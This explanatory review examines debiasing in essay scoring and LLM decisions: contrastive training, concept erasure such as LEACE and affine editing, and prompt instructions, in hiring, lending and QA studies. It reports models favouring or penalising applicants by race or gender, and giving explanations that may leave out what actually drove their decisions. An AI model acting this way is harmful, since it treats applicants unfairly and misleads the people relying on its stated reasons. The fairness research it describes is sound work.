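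The table shows averages over three runs. The gap is the difference in average error between native speakers and English learners among essays rated above 0.8.

| Method | QWK | Gap among strong essays | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no debiasing | 0.701 | 0.203 | – |
| DeBERTa, no debiasing | 0.728 | 0.103 | – |
| DeBERTa, reweighting | 0.732 | 0.094 | 8.7% |
| DeBERTa, adversarial training | 0.701 | 0.071 | 31.1% |
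| DeBERTa, FairFil without matched ratings | 0.739 | 0.081 | 21.4% |
| DeBERTa, CL-MEP in one direction | 0.741 | 0.081 | 21.4% |
| DeBERTa, full CL-MEP | 0.756 | 0.062 | 39.9% |

On a scale from 1 to 6, the gap fell from about half a point to 0.3 points. Fan and Yun conclude that fairness and accuracy don't have to conflict. In their results, changing the underlying model from RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, to DeBERTa halved the gap before any debiasing, a larger improvement than CL-MEP added.

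The results also depend on the settings. When Fan and Yun raised the required difference in distance from 1 to 2, QWK dropped to 0.718, below the baseline, and the gap was no smaller, at 0.064.

### Is there really no trade-off?

All the native speakers' essays came from ASAP 2.0, but about two thirds of the English learners' essays came from ELLIPSE. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) describes the ASAP 2.0 essays as argumentative and based on source texts. The ELLIPSE questions required no background knowledge, and its raters judged proficiency in English. A rating of 0.8 therefore means different things in the two collections. A scorer that handles one collection better than the other will show a gap between native speakers and English learners even if it treats the two groups alike within ASAP 2.0.

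CL-MEP may have narrowed the gap partly by bringing the two rating scales into line. One of Fan and Yun's tests suggests this. They matched essays whose scores were within 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 of each other, and got gaps of 0.068, 0.062 and 0.079 respectively. But ASAP 2.0 has only six score levels, which are 0.2 apart after rescaling, so all three tolerances select the same pairs within that dataset. Apart from chance variation between runs, the results could differ only because of pairs that matched an ASAP essay with an ELLIPSE essay.

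Comparing the two groups within ASAP 2.0 alone would avoid the problem. Fan and Yun calculated QWK separately for each collection and averaged the results, but they published the gap only for the two collections combined.

CL-MEP's scores were also about 0.03 too low overall, or 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Adding 0.03 to every score would correct the average without changing the gap, and Fan and Yun recommend recalibrating. Without recalibration, some students in both groups who are near a pass mark would fail because of the shift. The shift also makes the narrower gap harder to interpret, because strong English learners' scores might have risen by 0.041, or they might have risen by 0.011 while native speakers' fell by 0.03. Fan and Yun list average error by group among their measures but publish no figures for it.

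The higher QWK may have little to do with fairness. CL-MEP trained for longer than the baseline, and all three contrastive methods raised QWK, including the one that didn't match ratings. Sorting essays by quality could help any scorer. Fan and Yun didn't test triplets that matched ratings but ignored language background, which would have shown whether pairing across groups caused the increase.

Fan and Yun also examined 214 English learners' essays that the baseline had underrated and CL-MEP had raised. These essays had longer sentences (21.8 words, compared with 16.2 for English learners' essays in general) and fewer grammar errors. Fan and Yun infer that the baseline had mistaken complex sentences for errors. But better essays tend to have both features, and a scorer that pulls scores toward the average underrates better essays most. Comparing these essays with underrated essays that CL-MEP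 failed to raise would be more informative.

The comparison with adversarial training is weak as well. Fan and Yun report just one weight, λ = 0.1, and don't say whether the critic saw the human ratings. If it didn't, the training may have removed valid information about quality along with the clues to language background. A different weight or critic might have reduced accuracy less.

Fan and Yun write that adversarial training substantially lowers QWK in essay scoring, but they cite a comparison by Yang and colleagues in which none of the nine scorers used adversarial training. Yang and colleagues also say they offer no definite solutions to the unfairness they found. Fan and Yun credit Zhang and colleagues with gradient reversal, although that paper uses the projection step instead. Apart from separate work on the ELPA21 speaking test, the evidence on adversarial training considered here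 comes from tweets, census records and the one setting Fan and Yun studied.

### Equal ratings may not mean equal quality

CL-MEP treats two essays with the same human rating as equally good. Suppose raters take a point off every English learner's essay for unusual phrasing. The method will then match a learner's essay that deserves a 5 with a native speaker's essay that deserves a 4, and train the model to treat them as equals. Ratings can also reflect features other than quality. In ASAP 2.0, ratings correlate with essay length at 0.71, according to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), so essays with the same rating will often be similarly long.

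If the ratings are biased, QWK can also point in the wrong direction. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, studied 1,840 essays from a Brazilian exam whose raters had to explain their scores in comments. They looked for comments with an unusual pattern of subjective language and removed the corresponding essays from the training data. (Fan and Yun cite this paper as evidence against reweighting, which it didn't test.)

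Removing 30 percent of the essays lowered the best scorer's agreement with the ordinary ratings from 0.446 to 0.386. But its agreement with more careful ratings rose from 0.521 to 0.571 when Amorim and colleagues tested it on 50 essays to which three expert linguists, instructed to be impartial, had given similar scores. The test was small, and the study examined subjective judgment in general, not prejudice against a group. Still, if the raters in Fan and Yun's data did penalize English learners, part of CL-MEP's higher QWK could come from copying that penalty more closely.

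## Can group information be erased from a finished model?

A developer can edit a finished model's embeddings so that a simple linear classifier can no longer tell groups apart, but more complex layers can often still recover the difference. The most encouraging test was on resume screening, where gaps in interview rates by race and gender had reached 12 percentage points. The gaps fell below 2.5 points on the four models the researchers could edit. The method is much less suitable for language tests, because native language and English proficiency overlap, so erasing information about native language also removes some information about proficiency.

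### A direction in the embedding

Concept erasure assumes that an attribute corresponds to a direction in embedding space. If an embedding had only two numbers, it would be a point on a map, and moving it northeast might make an essay look more like a native speaker's. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose a scoring model gives four essays the embeddings in the second column.

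| Essay | Original | After projection | Moved to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker 1 | (7, 1) | (3, −3) | (6, 0) |
| Native speaker 2 | (1, 7) | (−3, 3) | (0, 6) |
| English learner 1 | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (4, 2) |
| English learner 2 | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Native speakers' average | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| English learners' average | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. In the original embeddings, the two numbers add up to 8 for native speakers and 4 for English learners, so a cut-off of 6 separates the groups perfectly.

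Projection removes the difference in three steps:

1. Subtract one group's average from the other's to get the direction: d = (4, 4) − (2, 2) = (2, 2).
2. Calculate how far each embedding x extends along that direction: c = (x · d) / (d · d). For (7, 1), this is (14 + 2) / 8 = 2.
3. Subtract that part: x − c × d = (7, 1) − (4, 4) = (3, −3).

Both groups now average (0, 0). Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, can do no better on the edited embeddings than giving every essay a 50 percent chance of having been written by a native speaker.

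The groups still differ, because the square of the first number is 9 for both native speakers and 1 for both English learners. A neural network can learn to use that difference. Even a hand-picked linear cut-off beats chance, since labelling an essay as a native speaker's when its first number is above 2 gets three of the four right. Projection only guarantees that a linear classifier trained in the usual way will not learn to tell the groups apart.

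### Repeated projection, LEACE and the midpoint

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds its directions by training classifiers. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects the embeddings onto the classifier's nullspace, the part of the space that doesn't affect its predictions. It repeats these steps until a new classifier can no longer predict the attribute.

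INLP can remove a lot of the embedding. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their method, LEAst-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

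LEACE relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. The "if" part has a short proof. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding. The usual measures of error are convex, which means that spreading predictions out around their average never reduces the average error. So the classifier can't do better than it would if every essay had its group's average embedding. If those averages are equal, the classifier would then give every essay the same output, so it can't beat a constant guess.

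Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE uses the smallest one, as measured by the average squared change to the embeddings:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average of all embeddings. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example, LEACE produces the last column of the table. The developer needs to know the writers' groups to fit the formula, but not to apply it to a new essay.

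Affine editing is a similar method for models whose later layers stay unchanged. Plain projection sets each embedding's position along the direction to zero, which in the example moves all the essays to the area around (0, 0). The later layers may never have received embeddings like that in training. Affine editing moves every embedding to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, which in the example gives the same result as LEACE. More generally, *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a direction is a special case of LEACE when the embeddings average zero and vary equally in all directions.

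### What a later layer can still use

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The edit lowered accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. It cut the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap rose to 0.158, about four fifths of its original size.

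This is probably because LEACE equalizes the average embeddings for women and men overall, but not within each profession. Female and male nurses can still have different average embeddings, and a refitted classifier can use that difference. A developer who erases information about native language from an essay scorer and then retrains its output layer could see the gap return in the same way.

Nonlinear classifiers recover much more. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from four image models' embeddings of face photos. They measured what remained by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random photo with the attribute above one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

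| Classifier, after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the photos used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear, on new photos | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, on new photos | 0.86–0.90 |

The first row is 0.50 by construction, so it isn't evidence that the erasure worked. The second is slightly higher because the averages are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the edit. The third row shows that most of the information survived. These results are for images, and the figures for text could differ, but the theorem doesn't rule out neural networks recovering the information from text embeddings either.

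The effect of linear erasure therefore depends on where the developer makes the edit. If only a linear output layer follows, as in many essay scorers, erasure blocks most of the ways that layer could use the attribute. If the edit comes earlier, the remaining layers are nonlinear and may recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn and fits each edit to the output of the layers already edited. They conjecture that it is infeasible to stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute without damaging the embeddings, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

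*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information could survive if an edit did remove every trace of an attribute:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

X is the original embedding, Z the edited one and A the attribute. The left side is the information the edited embeddings keep about the originals. The right side is the information in the originals beyond the attribute. Suppose a model used eight embeddings, all equally often, four for native speakers and four for English learners. Identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits, and one of those bits gives the group, so the edited embeddings can keep at most 2 bits.

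An edit can reach this limit by pairing each native speaker's embedding with an English learner's and making the two identical. But the bound does not require the paired essays to be equally good. If the edit pairs a strong essay with a weak one, any scorer that uses the edited embeddings must give both essays the same score.

### Resume screening with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested affine editing on a high-stakes decision. They took 111 real resumes from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White, female or male applicant, and asked chatbots whether to interview the person. Each request included one of four anti-bias instructions:

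- a reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a stronger warning about legal consequences, which also ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups;
- an instruction to check the assessment for hidden assumptions;
- a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring, which warned against replacing one bias with another.

When the models were given only a resume and an instruction, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and White applicants grew from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, a model with freely downloadable weights. For three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points. The study's largest average gap across the four instructions was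 12 points, and single instructions produced gaps of up to 15.

Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black over White applicants and female over male ones. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting it made little difference. The same bias appeared with text from Palantir, a data analysis company.

Small changes to the request had unpredictable effects. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants. The reasons never mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her government IT skills were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same resume, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

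Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models:

1. They ran each model on short, artificial decision scenarios that signalled a person's race or gender, and averaged the embeddings for each group at every layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a race direction and a gender direction, each called u below.
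3. They calculated the midpoint b between the two groups along each direction.
4. As the model read a resume, the program changed every embedding v, at every word and layer, to v − Σ (v · u − b) × u, where the sum covers both directions.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. The table shows the edit's side effects on scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on the share of applicants the model recommended for interview in the realistic setting.

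| Model | MMLU, before and after | Recommended, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

The knowledge scores fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models. The method uses the midpoint because, in early trials, setting the directions to zero left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

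The edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient as well as less biased. Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in the last column mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this model's average rising by 13.5 points. Raising every applicant's chances to those of the most favoured group would increase the average by roughly half the race gap plus half the gender gap, which is at most about 12 points if neither gap exceeds 12.

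The study can't show whether the edited models chose better applicants, because nobody had rated the resumes. A model that recommended people at random would also have had gaps near zero. The knowledge test makes such a severe failure unlikely, but it doesn't measure how well a model judges resumes.

### Inferring race from a college

Removing names from resumes doesn't remove every clue to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous resumes and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown or Emory signalled a White one. The researchers chose colleges of broadly comparable standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta.

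The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed most of the gap. This is the strongest evidence that the edit does more than hide names, because Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions without using colleges. Colleges may also signal prestige or other qualities, but an edit aimed at race would be less likely to remove a preference based on those.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

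Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit or hire invented applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. To look for the part of the embedding that carried race, the researchers replaced part of one applicant's embedding with another's and checked whether the decision changed as it would if the applicants had swapped names.

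In Gemma, racial information took up 500 of 2,048 dimensions. Replacing the values in those dimensions with their average over all races reduced bias by 57 percent in admissions and 37 percent in hiring. Projecting out those dimensions reduced bias even more in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. Removing 500 random dimensions also made it reject everyone, so the problem was probably the number of dimensions removed, not the loss of racial information.

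The edit was also fragile. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of sentences, averaging out race cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41 to 4 percent. Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem, so they took their directions from texts other than the resumes. They also removed only one direction per attribute and used larger models. Neither study tested which of these differences made Karvonen and Marks's edit more reliable.

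*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides a partial check on the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, but does not test the edit. It compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of bias had reversed between model generations. Some models favoured names associated with Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction, but their gap was much larger, at 12 points in their most biased setting.

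In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) apply a related edit to models that make predictions from tables of data. They warn that a model may encode an attribute along several directions, and that the direction a developer finds may also encode unrelated information. The second problem could explain why Gemma-3 12B became more lenient.

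### Who can make the edit?

All these methods require access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but only the companies that own those models could have edited them. An employer or school that wants to use erasure must run an open model, train its own, or persuade its supplier to make the edit.

Affine editing also has to run every time the model reads a text. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) instead changes the model's weights once, so the edited model runs like any other. It starts from sentences with a blank, such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". For each sentence, it calculates how training would change the weights to make "she" more likely and how it would change them to make "he" more likely. The difference between the two shows which weights affect the gender the model predicts.

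A small network learns to compress these changes into a single number h, close to 1 for one gender and −1 for the other, and to turn that number back into a change to the weights. The developer then updates the model:

new weights = old weights + α × dec(h)

where dec(h) is the change that the network produces from h, and α controls its size. Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and α for each network. They tested seven language models and got their best results on gender by combining GRADIEND with INLP.

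The researchers didn't test the method on scoring, and it would be hard to apply to English learners' essays. It needs a word to leave blank, such as a pronoun or the name of a religion, and no single word identifies the writer as an English learner.

### When the attribute and the skill overlap

The average embeddings of native speakers' and English learners' essays differ partly because the groups write differently at the same level of skill and partly because they have different proportions of strong essays. LEACE removes the whole difference, so any linear score computed from the edited embeddings has the same average in both groups, even if their real skills differ.

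Suppose that 60 percent of native speakers' essays and 30 percent of English learners' essays are strong, and that a fair scorer gives strong essays a 5 and weak ones a 3. The group averages are then 4.2 and 3.6. After LEACE, a linear scorer must give both groups the same average. If it still scores strong essays 2 points above weak ones within each group, it must score English learners 0.6 points higher than native speakers whose essays are equally good. In the speech data of Loukina and colleagues, the shift between German and Japanese speakers would be about one point on a four-point scale.

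He and colleagues proved that when the attribute and the skill are associated, a linear score that still measures the skill can't give the groups equal averages both overall and among people with the same skill. This applies to LEACE and to any other edit that equalizes the groups' overall averages.

An experiment on chest X-rays demonstrated this drawback. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 percent of images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. The experiment compared LEACE with a variant that equalizes the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis.

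| Edit | Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier (AUROC) | Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE damaged the diagnosis far more and didn't hide the tube any better. Most of the damage came from confusing patients who had both a collapsed lung and a tube with patients who had neither. In essay scoring, the equivalent would be confusing strong essays by native speakers with weak ones by English learners.

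An essay scorer could use the same variant by equalizing the groups' average embeddings among essays with the same human rating. This is close to what the conditional score difference measures, and it would preserve real differences in proficiency. But it needs enough essays from each group at every score level, and top-scoring essays by English learners are often scarce. It also treats the ratings as correct, so a deduction that raters make for every English learner would remain after the edit. He and colleagues tested the variant only on images with yes-or-no labels, and on the face photos it helped only when the two attributes were strongly associated.

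Holstege and colleagues tried to protect the skill with another method, SPLICE, which equalizes the groups' averages while preserving the embedding's covariance with the task label. For a scorer with a refitted linear output layer, SPLICE may have no advantage over LEACE. They prove that the two methods then lead to identical predictions, unless the training penalizes large weights.

SPLICE is more useful when the later layers stay fixed. In Llama 2 7B, it reduced the influence of stereotypes (a plumber is probably a man) on the choice between "he" and "she", but preserved the influence of facts (a waitress is a woman). This was possible because each profession had separate scores for stereotype and fact. Doing the same for an English test would require labels showing which unusual phrasing should lower the score and which should not affect it.

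Resume screening avoids much of this difficulty because a researcher can change an applicant's name without changing the qualifications. Researchers can't change an essay writer's native language this way, but a developer could erase a direction calculated from texts that merely state it. The college experiment gives some reason to hope that such a direction would also cover indirect clues. But nobody in these studies tested whether it would cover a real learner's grammar and phrasing and, if so, whether the model could still measure the writer's English as well after the erasure.

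## Is it enough to tell the model to be fair?

Telling a model to be fair sometimes works, but not reliably enough to use without testing. In a mortgage experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt eliminated the racial gap in loan approvals. In studies of hiring, similar instructions had little consistent effect, and some widened the gap between men and women. Removing names works well against bias that the names trigger, but an essay contains many other clues to its writer's background. New instructions can also raise or lower everyone's scores, so a pass mark set under the old ones may no longer be right.

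### What a user can change

A school or employer that rents a chatbot still controls what the model reads. It can:

- add an anti-bias instruction, such as telling the model to disregard the writer's native language;
- ask the model to give reasons before its score;
- include worked examples, which are texts with the right answers or scores attached;
- have the model check its own answer for bias and then answer again;
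- anonymize the text by removing names and similar details before the model sees it.

These methods work on closed models, and most add only a few sentences to each request, though self-checking needs a second request. The user can apply them without knowing anyone's race or native language. Checking whether they worked is harder and requires either group data or a counterfactual test.

### A sentence that closed a gap

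Early results were promising. In 2023, Anthropic found that Claude 2.0 discriminated for and against certain groups in some high-stakes decisions, and that wording the request carefully significantly reduced both effects.

The best evidence in favour comes from mortgages. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real American loan applications and made six versions of each, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points.

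The researchers then repeated the experiment with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. In a separate test, they told the model to comply with fair lending laws. The table uses the figures from their 2025 revision.

| Instruction | Gap in approvals (percentage points) | Gap in interest rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Comply with fair lending laws | about 2.5 | about 0.25 |
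| Use no bias | about 0 | 0.14 |

The simpler wording eliminated the approval gap at every credit score and cut the interest rate gap by about 60 percent. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the legal wording might be less effective because it relates less directly to the decision.

This was an easy test, because the application explicitly stated the person's race. Lenders would rarely tell a model an applicant's race, but they might well give it the applicant's name. When only the name signalled race, the gaps without any instruction were smaller, at 1.3 points for approvals and 0.10 points for interest rates. When only the city signalled race, the interest rate gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not significant. Bowen and colleagues did not test whether the instruction would remove these smaller gaps, and they tried it only on GPT-4 Turbo.

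### Less bias, or fewer answers?

An instruction can improve a bias measure just by making the model more cautious. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions about social groups. Suppose a passage says that a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old took a software course, and the question asks who fell behind. The right answer is "unknown". If the passage adds that the 25-year-old fell behind, the right answer becomes the 25-year-old. A good debiasing method would stop the model from guessing when the passage doesn't give the answer, without affecting its responses when the passage does.

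| Model and method | Correct when the passage leaves the answer open | Correct when the passage gives the answer | "Unknown" when the passage gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no debiasing | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, self-checking | 87.4% | 64.7% | 30.9% |
| GPT-3.5, added phrase | 93.2% | 52.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B, no debiasing | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
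| Mistral 7B, self-checking | 42.0% | 67.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B, added phrase | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% |
| Mistral 7B, step-by-step reasoning | 85.3% | 37.1% | 54.3% |

All three methods made both models say "unknown" more often, whether or not the passage gave the answer. The standard bias score hides this problem. For open questions it is

s = (1 − a) × b

where a is the share of open questions the model answers with "unknown", and b measures how far its definite answers lean towards stereotypes when the passage gives the answer. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Mistral's score from 3.0 to 0.7, although b rose slightly, from 4.7 to 4.8. The entire improvement came from saying "unknown" more often.

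A scoring model usually has to give a score, so the results without an "unknown" option are more relevant. When the passage gave the answer, Mistral was right 87.8 percent of the time without debiasing, but only about 66 percent of the time with the added phrase or step-by-step reasoning. A cautious essay scorer might instead score more essays near the middle of the scale. That would narrow the gaps between groups but also lower the scores of the best English learners. Yang and colleagues didn't test scoring, so this is only a possibility.

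Self-checking also works only if the model can recognise bias. Llama 2 7B labelled more than 90 percent of unbiased answers as biased. It is a small model from 2023, and current models may be much better at this. But Yang and colleagues found that several newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, also fell back on answering "unknown".

### Worked examples and other remedies

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods on pronoun resolution. It measured bias as the absolute difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains "he" and when it contains "she", averaged over 40 occupations. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy measured only on sentences that have one right answer.

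| Method | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| Anti-bias instruction | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| Self-checking | 29.6% | 93.6% |
| 100 worked examples that contradict stereotypes | 15.1% | 87.7% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| Stating a reversed stereotype ("most drummers are women") | 9.3% | 96.0% |

The instruction barely helped, and self-checking made the bias slightly worse. The worked examples nearly halved it, but they included extra examples for the occupations where the model was most biased, so the user had to measure the bias first. Reversed stereotypes would be a poor choice for scoring, because telling a model that English learners write better than native speakers would replace one prejudice with another.

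Sivakumar and colleagues emphasize that each occupation's bias under prompting correlates with the model's original bias for that occupation, at 0.90 or more however they varied the worked examples. Prompting could still have reduced the bias, because a correlation shows whether the same occupations remain the most biased, not how large the bias is. A method that halved the bias for every occupation would still give a correlation of 1.

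Results also differ between models. The placeholder method disrupted the original pattern of bias in Llama 3 8B, lowering the correlation to 0.69, but hardly did so in Falcon 40B (0.93) or Mistral 7B (0.95). A user who switches models therefore has to test the method again.

### Hiring instructions that failed

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024 on 120 resumes with the applicant's name or pronouns changed. On average, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, though most recommended lower pay for women. The study also tried asking the models for reasons, adding a statement that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion and wanted unbiased evaluations, and doing both.

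None of these prompts consistently reduced bias. Under one of them, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly by applicants' pronouns without the diversity statement (p = 0.26), but with it the difference was far too large to be chance (p < 10⁻⁸⁶).

The study's overall measure of bias is based on 1 − p, which shows how confident one can be that a gap exists, not how big the gap is. If an instruction shrank a gap enough to raise p from 0.0001 to 0.01, the measure would fall only from 0.9999 to 0.99. Gerszberg and colleagues may therefore have missed some partial improvements. This limitation can't explain the GPT-3.5 result, though, because the resumes and names were the same with and without the statement.

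*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in Japanese. The models rated 60 resumes from 1 to 10, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The same resumes scored 0.16 points higher on average under female names. The researchers then told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name.

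The instruction had no significant effect. It narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.02 points, with an uncertainty range from a 0.07-point reduction to a 0.02-point increase. That range rules out anything like the complete success with mortgage approvals, but not a reduction of about 40 percent. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might do better.

Asking models for reasons did not consistently make them fairer in hiring either. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Small Changes, Big Impact* when they had 18 models assess resumes with and without giving a short explanation. Explanations could also increase the differences between groups. An explanation may leave out what actually influenced the decision, so it isn't good evidence that the model ignored the applicant's group.

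### Why did the mortgage instruction work?

The mortgage model reacted strongly to an explicit racial label, and an instruction may suppress such a strong reaction more easily than a subtle one. After the instruction, an interest rate gap of 0.14 points remained, close to the 0.10 points that names alone produced without any instruction. In the Japanese study, the gap was subtle from the start, and even an instruction that specifically mentioned the name barely changed it.

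How well an instruction works may also depend on the task. A loan application consists mostly of numbers with a known bearing on risk, such as income, debts and credit score. Judging whether someone would make a good manager leaves more room for impressions that an instruction can't easily remove. Context can also stop an instruction from working, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added details about real companies to their hiring requests.

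The results may also differ because the models were biased in different directions. GPT-4 Turbo disadvantaged Black borrowers, so a request for fairness pushed against its bias. The hiring models already favoured women. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention the theory that companies overcorrected when they trained chatbots not to discriminate against women. If so, a statement about diversity could make a model favour women even more.

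None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, and they used different models and wordings, so the explanations are tentative. But they suggest that instructions will work least well for essays. Evidence of an English learner's background is spread throughout the text that the model has to judge, so the model can't disregard it by skipping one line. The chatbots that Jadhav and colleagues tested, for instance, penalised slang heavily despite being told to ignore style.

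### Removing the name

Removing a protected attribute is more dependable than asking a model to ignore it, provided that nothing else in the text reveals it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace each applicant's name with a placeholder, nearly the whole gender gap disappeared. This was inevitable, because the male and female versions of each resume differed only in the name. The result shows that the program found the names, but not that anonymization would close the gap for real resumes.

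In slides on the same mortgage project, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report a more realistic test, using 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' actual races and credit scores. When the application stated the borrower's race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended interest rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for others with similar credit scores, debts and loan sizes relative to the property's value. When the application omitted race, the difference was 0.06 points and not statistically significant. Black borrowers were no more likely to fall behind on their payments, so withholding race did not remove useful information about risk.

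Those applications contained little besides financial data, whereas resumes include details about a person's life. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 resumes without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups. One version might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. The qualifications stayed the same, and the researchers left out job advertisements that required a particular language.

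The models identified the intended ethnicity and gender accurately, with F1 scores of at least 0.93 and 0.91 respectively, where 1 is perfect. They also tended to favour resumes with details associated with Chinese and white men. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages on the resumes, and gender mainly from hobbies and activities. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 for ethnicity changed little when the researchers removed only the details other than languages, but fell from 0.97 to 0.13 when they removed the languages too.

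Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real resumes would usually be harder to classify. Deleting more information is still not an easy solution, because it may hide an applicant's strengths. A second language or a volunteer post, for example, can be a real qualification for some jobs.

Essays are even harder to anonymize, because chatbots can often recognize a writer's language background from the writing. Correcting the grammar before scoring might be reasonable on a science test, but not on an English test.

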